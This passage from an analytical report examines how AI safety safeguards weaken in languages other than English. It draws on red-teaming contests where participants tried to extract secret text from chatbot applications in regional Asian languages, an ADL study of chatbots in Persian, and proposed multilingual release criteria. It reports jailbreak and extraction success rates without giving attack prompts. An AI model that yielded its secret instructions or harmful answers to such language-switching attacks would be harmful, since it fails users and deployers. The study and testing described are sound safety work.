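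The contest's scoring also shaped its best-known result, that 86.1% of the bias incidents needed only one prompt. Participants earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and only one for succeeding with three, so they had good reason to prefer short attempts. The marketing magazine Campaign Asia, which reported the figure, took it to show how easily models produce biased answers.

Contests are better at finding kinds of failure that a translated test would miss. A Thai participant gave a model a false and insulting explanation of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it as fact. People often use the idiom for someone clever or experienced. Other accepted answers are less convincing, because the question forced the model to choose between two groups. IMDA notes that a model may pick whichever group comes first, and suggests reversing the order to check.

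### The 2026 contest

IMDA ran another contest in January 2026, with over 80 participants from 14 countries. This time it measured success as a share of all attempts. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes seven simulated applications, each containing a piece of secret text. Participants tried to extract the text using English and a regional language such as Khmer, Lao, Burmese or Filipino.

IMDA sorted the attempts into four groups of techniques, and the gap in success rates between languages varied widely among them. Rates were higher in the regional languages for three groups (59% versus 48%, 53% versus 22%, and 47% versus 46%) and lower for the fourth (26% versus 38%).

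These rates have a proper denominator, but participants chose what to try and faced the same seven challenges in both languages. If they did the English challenges first, practice alone would have improved their results in the other language. The regional figures are also averages over countries, so they don't show whether Khmer was weaker than Thai. In at least one case, weaknesses did not transfer easily between languages, as Vietnamese prompts that had worked well on the Vietnamese applications were less successful on applications in other languages, such as Malay.

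IMDA official Ramiah warned in an interview for GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that guardrails that look robust in English "can quietly fail when users switch languages". The contest results support that warning for the applications tested. Those applications ran on only two models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and a version of SEA-LION built on Gemma, so the results may be weak evidence about other model families.

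### Four chatbots in Persian and English

The institutes mostly tested models in their own software. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested chatbots on their developers' platforms in March 2026. For its study *Lost in Translation*, the ADL asked ChatGPT (GPT-5), Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 about antisemitism and the war in Iran, in English and Persian.

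ADL found all four models less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian than in English. One question used a derogatory adjective meaning "Jewlike". Gemini's English answers called it an antisemitic trope, while its Persian answers mostly discussed national interests and geopolitical strategy. ADL points out that the adjective is common in everyday Persian, so Persian training text may contain many uses of it and few objections.

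Persian answers were also less informed. Researchers collected nearly 300 links from ChatGPT's English answers and none from its Persian ones. Claude's English answers gave dates and casualty figures for the war, but some of its Persian answers described a war as hypothetical or said there was none. At least one of its Persian answers had current information.

ADL does not know why this happened. The chatbots may have searched the web less often for questions in Persian, which would explain the missing links, the outdated facts and the variation between answers to the same question. If so, the fault would be in the product as a whole, and a test of the model without its search tool could not detect it.

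The ADL study gives no rates, so readers cannot tell how large the gap was or which chatbot did worst. Its description of the experiment is also inconsistent. Eight prompts, each asked ten times in each of two languages on four platforms, would produce 640 answers, but ADL reports 800. One of its tables lists a "Prompt 10", and ten prompts would give exactly 800.

Translation is a more serious concern because ADL used a Gemini model to translate the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker checked a random sample of only 20, plus some of the answers quoted in the report. Machine translation can easily change how firm or hesitant a sentence sounds, which is much of what ADL was comparing. It could not have removed hundreds of links or caused an answer to show no knowledge of a war, so the evidence for the gap in knowledge is stronger.

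Most of the tests described earlier would largely miss these failures. An answer about geopolitics that ignores a slur contains no dangerous instructions, so a typical LLM judge would probably mark it safe. ADL wrote its questions with a conspiracy-minded user in mind. The study therefore shows what a Persian speaker could receive, but it does not estimate how many people have received such answers or been harmed by them.

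### What developers say about language support

Outside testers need to know which languages a model is supposed to handle. IMDA found this information hard to collect in 2024, because some developers listed languages and others did not. The table shows what testers reported about developers' statements. The last three rows are from the agent test, in which the models are unnamed.

| Model | Developer's statement about languages |
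|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | does not support Korean |
| Aya 23 8B | supports many languages |
| Claude 3.5 | no claims about proficiency in any language, and no clear statement of limits |
| Claude, as ADL quotes Anthropic in 2026 | performance varies and is particularly strong in widely spoken languages |
| Larger agent | multilingual, with no languages specified |
| Smaller agent | supports English, French and Hindi, among the nine languages tested |
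| Smaller LLM judge | supports only English |

A statement that performance varies by language is accurate but is little use to a Persian speaker. Microsoft's list of eight languages for its content filters is more useful. Even when a developer clearly states which languages it supports, testers can overlook it. In the agent test, the smaller judge graded answers in all nine languages, although its developer claimed support only for English. It disagreed with people more than the other judge did.

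Lists of supported languages can also affect which gaps a test finds. For its 2024 contest, IMDA avoided giving countries models that did not support their language at all. This was fairer to the developers, but it left out some of the combinations most likely to fail. The joint test included Cantonese and Telugu, which neither model officially supported. The Telugu annotator argued that a model that has not been rigorously tested in the language should usually say that it does not understand, which the models very rarely did. This rule would prevent some harmful or invented answers, but it would also stop Telugu speakers from getting answers to harmless questions that the model could have handled.

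IMDA wants developers to state a model's proficiency in each language and to agree on common standards for doing so. Vij and colleagues recommend that developers also test safety with prompts in the languages of the countries where they deploy a model, especially the languages they officially support. Proficiency ratings alone would not be enough, because in the joint test the models' Korean was mostly fluent and grammatical, yet jailbreaks succeeded more often in Korean than in English.

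## How a language shortfall should count in a release decision

Current rules give developers little guidance on whether weak safeguards in one language should delay a release. Several agreements call for companies to manage risks or to test in more languages, but each company still decides how unsafe a model may be in a language such as Swahili or Yoruba.

### What current rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. A company first writes a safety framework that divides risks into levels and explains which of them the company considers acceptable. Before it puts a model on the market, it analyses the model's risks and compares them with those criteria. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats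 the analysis.

Meta and xAI had such frameworks by August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The code's list of what a framework must contain does not mention language, so a company could apply its limits to the average across all languages or to each language separately, as long as it justified the choice.

A provision on testing methods gives developers more reason to test in languages other than English. Tests must match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Almost any misuser has access to a translation service, and a company that sells a model in Nigeria should expect prompts in Yoruba. But a company could read the provision more narrowly, because the summary's examples include computing time,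 tools and prompt engineering, but not translation.

The code may also miss some of the models with the widest gaps. The code's chairs, whose statement appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, wrote these rules for about 5 to 15 companies. The AI Act presumes that a model is covered by them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Llama 3.1-8B, which had the widest gap in the MultiJail replication, is probably well below that threshold.

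One of the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 is to work with governments on test data and expertise for "under-represented languages and cultural contexts", in the Indian technology ministry's words. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers, according to Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The ministry's description, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), also allows companies "flexibility" in how they evaluate their models.

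As described, the commitment is to evaluate models, not to reach a particular score, so a company could measure an unsafe-response rate of 20% in Yoruba and still release the model. The stated aim is to make AI work well in more languages, which is different from making it refuse harmful requests in them.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, 2026) welcome the commitment but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They call for independent tests and for companies to publish detailed results regularly, including for problems the companies decide not to fix. Others also saw the commitments as a first step at best. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan (*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026) that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of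 Life Institute complained that many of the risks discussed at the summit were missing from its official outcome.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the whole system. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026), which describes the text in detail, mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats but not language.

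The outside auditor assesses whether the controls work as the company intended. An auditor could therefore approve a filter that misses most harmful prompts in Hausa if the company intended it to work only in English. This could change, because the companies agreed to keep meeting to set standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the text as deliberately light and says it leaves room for later laws.

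The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief is the most specific about language, although it is only guidance and covers only advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since nobody can test 7,000 languages fully, the Forum suggests three tiers.

| Tier | Languages | What an evaluation programme provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-priority languages, chosen for number of speakers, presence of threat actors, available resources, and variety of scripts and language families | full capability |
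| 2 | Additional languages | basic capability |
| 3 | Low-resource languages | a minimum safety floor and targeted research |

Jailbreak tests should cover a wider range of languages. The forum also advises against relying on a single aggregate score. It recommends reporting results separately by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by attack method, along with how often graders disagreed.

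The tiers help a developer decide how much to test, but not what result to accept. The forum gives no figure for the minimum safety floor. In the five-language example, Yoruba would probably be in the third tier. Its 20% rate would pass a limit of 25% but fail a limit of 5%.

### Four possible criteria

A developer that wants a numerical rule has at least four to choose from. The limits in the table are invented for illustration.

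| Criterion | Condition for release | Limit used here |
|---|---|---|
| Average limit | The usage-weighted average of unsafe-response rates is low enough | 2% |
| Floor | The unsafe-response rate is low enough in every language | 5% |
| Gap limit | No language's rate is too far above the English rate | 3 points |
| Severity limits | Every language meets a separate limit for each kind of harm | 10% for everyday harm, 1% for catastrophic misuse |

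The next table applies the first three to the model from the five-language example and to three variations on it. All four have the same mix of users.

| Model | English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba | Weighted average | Criteria it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 8% | 20% | 1.38% | average limit |
| Equal rates | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | floor, gap limit |
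| Low but unequal rates | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 3.8% | 0.58% | average limit, floor |
| Original with worse English | 17% | 1.5% | 3% | 8% | 20% | 14.18% | gap limit |

For each criterion, at least one model passes it but fails another. The original model passes the average limit because so few of its users write in Yoruba. The model with equal rates passes the floor, although it would give English speakers four times as many harmful answers as the original would.

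Severity limits require a breakdown by kind of harm. Suppose that 90% of the test requests concern everyday harms, such as insults and petty fraud, and 10% concern catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon. The original model's results could then look like this:

| Language | Everyday harm | Catastrophic misuse | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Swahili | 8.8% | 0.8% | 8% |
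| Yoruba | 22% | 2% | 20% |

Swahili fails the 5% floor but meets both severity limits, while Yoruba fails all three. A single floor can also be too lenient. A language with rates of 3% for everyday harm and 13% for catastrophic misuse would pass with an overall rate of 4%.

The result under any of these criteria can change if the developer changes the test prompts. In Akinode and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to an average of 4% of standard prompts in seven African languages, but 12% of locally authored ones, so its average would meet a 5% limit only on the standard prompts. DeepSeek 3.2's average would fail the gap limit on the standard prompts but pass it on the local ones.

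A release criterion has to name its test set, which should reflect how people will use the model. For example, for a service that provides reproductive health information in Tagalog, Bhatia and colleagues recommend testing with questions on that subject that reflect the situation in the Philippines, rather than general Tagalog prompts.

### How a gap limit can reward a worse model

The model with low but unequal rates is safer in every language than the model with equal rates, but it fails the gap limit by 0.3 points while the other passes. A developer could make the safer model pass by letting its English rate rise from 0.5% to 0.8%, which would make it less safe in English and no safer in any other language.

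Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. If equality is the goal, making the better-off worse off counts as progress even when no one gains. The problem also arises with real test results. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok was much less safe in English than in Bengali. A gap limit that flags only languages less safe than English would easily pass Bengali and miss Grok's poor safety in English.

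Grok would fail a limit on safety gaps between languages in either direction, but a model that was equally dangerous in every language would still pass. Only an absolute limit on how dangerous a model can be would keep that model from being approved.

A gap between languages is still worth measuring. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in English but only 80% in Yoruba, the difference suggests that better protection is technically possible and that the developer has not extended it to Yoruba. A gap can also reveal discrimination that a lenient minimum standard would allow. These are reasons to investigate the gap and make the developer explain it, but not to block a model that is safe enough in every language.

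### Catastrophic misuse

The argument for judging a model by its worst language is strongest for catastrophic misuse. One attacker who succeeds in the language with the weakest guardrails could harm people who speak any language, so averaging safety results across languages makes little sense.

The language with the highest unsafe-response rate is not necessarily the worst one for a release decision, because an answer can break the developer's policy and still be too vague, garbled or wrong to help the user. For cyberattacks and weapons, the forum advises developers to measure uplift, which is how much more a person could achieve with the model than without it.

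Suppose that, in the original example, 1 in 20 unsafe answers about catastrophic misuse gives real help in Yoruba, compared with 1 in 2 in Swahili. The share of requests that get real help is then 0.1% in Yoruba (2% × 1/20) and 0.4% in Swahili (0.8% × 1/2). The risk is therefore greater in Swahili, even though Swahili met the 1% limit on unsafe answers and Yoruba did not.

Even a 0.4% rate may be too high, because if attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would have a 33% chance of getting at least one useful answer. The limit should therefore depend partly on how many attempts a product allows before it suspends an account.

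Whether an answer helps also depends on who receives it. Someone who reads only Hausa may not be able to find the same information in a web search, even where an English reader might. The forum therefore recommends measuring what people can find in each language without the model. It adds that an answer may be more dangerous in a country with weak controls on biological materials.

Developers may struggle to make these judgements, because few people are both fluent in a given low-resource language and expert in a field such as virology. Developers could have the answers translated for English-speaking experts, but the forum warns that translators and translation services can leak dangerous material. Export controls may also restrict who can see the material.

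If nobody can judge whether the answers are useful, it is safer to assume that some are. Poor fluency is weak protection anyway, so a developer that improves a model's Yoruba should repeat these tests even if the safety training hasn't changed.

### Everyday harm

For everyday harm, there is a reasonable argument for using the average. In the five-language example, 100,000 harmful requests lead to 800 harmful answers in English and 100 in Yoruba. If the developer can make only one improvement, halving the English rate would prevent 400 harmful answers, while reducing the Yoruba rate to zero would prevent 100.

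Someone who cares only about total harm should choose the English improvement. The argument for a floor is that the distribution of harm also matters. A Yoruba speaker's harmful requests are 20 times as likely to get a harmful answer as an English speaker's, and many people cannot avoid that risk by switching to English. The product's benefits go mostly to users of better-protected languages.

The share of use can also be a poor guide to who gets hurt. Dangerous advice about self-harm usually hurts the user, but a convincing scam written in Yoruba hurts people who read Yoruba, many of whom may never have used the chatbot. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, so 0.5% of use could affect far more people than the chatbot's Yoruba-speaking users.

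The conflict between reducing the total and protecting the worst-off group may be smaller in practice, because a very high rate in one language may take few resources to reduce. Aziz and colleagues, for example, raised average refusals of harmful requests in six low-resource languages by 23 points with only 64 local examples per language. A developer that has not tried such a repair has a weak case for accepting a rate of 20% on the grounds that its resources are better used elsewhere.

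### The price of a strict floor

A strict floor can harm the people it is meant to protect by leaving them with no product or with one that refuses too much. Suppose Yoruba speakers send a chatbot a million requests a month, 1% of them harmful, and their only protection is a filter that catches 80% of the harmful ones. The scores of harmful and harmless requests are two standard deviations apart, as in the earlier bell-curve examples. To meet a 5% floor, the developer lowers the threshold until the filter catches 95%.

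| Decision for Yoruba | Harmful answers a month | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Release with the current filter | 2,000 | about 868,000 |
| Release with the stricter filter | 500 | about 632,000 |
| Withhold the language | 0 | 0 |

The stricter filter blocks about 157 more harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. Withholding the language altogether would prevent the remaining 500 harmful answers but leave about 1,265 harmless requests unanswered for each one. Even the stricter filter looks excessive if the typical harmful answer is an insult, but withholding the language may be justified if the typical answer is detailed advice on suicide.

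This comparison assumes that people do not switch to another product. If half of the Yoruba speakers switched to a competitor that answered 40% of harmful requests, they would receive 2,000 harmful answers a month, as many as before. Withholding the language would then reduce useful access without reducing harm. Developers have an interest in making this argument, so they should support it with test results for the products people would use instead.

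A limit on unsafe answers needs a matching limit on refusals of harmless requests. Otherwise a developer could meet it by refusing almost every request in a language such as Yoruba. Samwald and colleagues recognise a similar trade-off in the EU code, which encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value for medicine. A model that meets the first limit only by exceeding the second is not ready for general use in that language.

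### Languages nobody has tested

Most languages will have no test results, so a release rule needs a default for them. A developer could approve a language unless tests show that it exceeds the limit. Untested languages would then pass, and the developer could avoid a failing result by not testing. The alternative is to approve a language only if tests show that it meets the limit, so every untested language fails.

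The second rule is demanding even for languages that developers have tested. If the limit is 5%, a developer needs at least 59 prompts with no harmful answers to show with 95% confidence that a language complies. With 300 prompts, at most eight may get harmful answers. A language with a true harmful-answer rate of 4% meets the limit but would pass the 300-prompt test only about 15% of the time.

The right default depends on the stakes. For catastrophic misuse, the burden of proof should be on the developer, since attackers can look for weaknesses in languages it never tested. Samwald and colleagues include a precautionary principle in the EU code for risks that lack the data for a complete assessment, and the risks in untested languages fit that description.

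For everyday harm, blocking every untested language would exclude many people because of risks that may be small. A short screening test is a more proportionate default. Testing 100 languages with 59 prompts each takes 5,900 prompts. If a language passes only when the model gives no harmful answers, one with a true harmful-answer rate of 20% would have almost no chance of passing, and one with a rate of 1% would pass 55% of the time. Languages that fail could get a longer test before the developer restricts them.

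Assuming that a model is as safe in an untested language or dialect as in a related one would reduce testing, but the results for Tajik and the Arabic dialects suggest that this assumption is unreliable.

### Options between release and refusal

Developers usually have options between releasing a model everywhere and holding it back. They can limit the languages a product accepts, tighten its filters, admit some users before others, or release it with monitoring and a deadline for fixes. Users' ability to translate changes how each of these options works.

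A language limit has to stop the product from answering in the excluded language. Leaving Yoruba off the list of supported languages changes nothing if the model still replies in it. In the five-language example, blocking Yoruba would cut the highest rate among the available languages from 20% to 8%, the rate in Swahili, and blocking Swahili as well would cut it to 3%. Attackers could still use untested languages, so a limit meant to stop them has to allow only languages that have passed a test. The limit also depends on software that reliably recognises languages, including in mixed or romanised text.

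Ordinary Yoruba speakers could translate their questions into English, where the guardrails are stronger, but those who know no English could not check the translation. The product could translate for them, though it might make errors. A language limit also does little to protect people from fraud, because a scammer can have a message written in another language and then translate it. Protecting Yoruba readers from scams therefore depends partly on the English guardrails.

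Stricter filters block fewer harmless requests if they apply only to the most dangerous subjects. Suppose 1% of the harmless Yoruba requests in the earlier example touch on such subjects. Applying the stricter threshold only to these would block about 3,600 harmless requests a month, instead of about 358,000. The filter would have to recognise the subject of a request. The studies of small models' activations in Yoruba suggest that this may be easier than recognising harmful intent. The developer would need to apply the stricter threshold to these subjects in every language with weak guardrails, or attackers could switch to a language without it.

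Staged access means admitting a small group first, such as hospitals, universities or local companies whose staff write in the language. These users can report failures that a translated test would miss. The restriction should apply to accounts rather than countries, since Yoruba speakers, for example, live in many countries and an attacker anywhere can write in Yoruba. Approved users could write in Yoruba, while everyone else could use only the tested languages.

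A developer can also release a model with a known weakness, monitor it and promise a repair by a certain date. Under the EU code, companies already have to keep assessing risks after release. But an automatic monitor may be weak in the same language as the model, and random checks find few harmful answers. In the Yoruba example, the 2,000 harmful answers are 0.2% of all conversations, so fluent reviewers would find about two in every 1,000 they read. Repeating a fixed set of harmful prompts each month would show whether the repair is working with much less work.

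The deadline needs a consequence, such as automatically blocking the language if the rate is still above the limit. Without one, the developer could postpone the repair indefinitely. Monitoring works for everyday harms that the developer can detect and correct. It works poorly for catastrophic misuse, because a single useful answer can do the damage before anyone notices, and the recipient can translate it and pass it on.

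### When anyone can download the weights

All these options depend on the developer's control of the product. Once the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy without the developer's filters, language limits or monitoring. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the European Commission can enforce the rules from August 2, 2026, including by recalling models. A recall could stop official distribution but could not delete copies people had already downloaded.

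The worst language is not decisive for every kind of harm. People can also retrain an open model to stop refusing in any language, as others had done with the versions of Llama 3.1 used in the European refusal study, so a determined attacker with the weights does not need to find a language in which the model refuses less. For catastrophic misuse, the developer should therefore ask what the model could help someone do with its refusals removed. If that help would be unacceptable, publishing the weights would be unsafe even if the model had good refusal rates in every language.

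A release assessment should not treat a model's poor performance in a language as lasting protection against misuse. Other developers can train an open model further on local text, as the makers of AfriqueQwen3.5 did for African languages. This training may make the model much better at answering requests, including harmful ones, without improving its refusals.

The language gap still matters for everyday harm because most people who use an open model through someone else's app will not retrain it. They depend on the model's original refusals and on whatever filters the app's maker adds. The model's developer can publish error rates for each language and release a filter that works in the weak ones, although it cannot make anyone use the filter. It can also offer the model through its own service first, while it can still withdraw it, and publish the weights only after testing and repairing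 the safeguards in the weakest languages.
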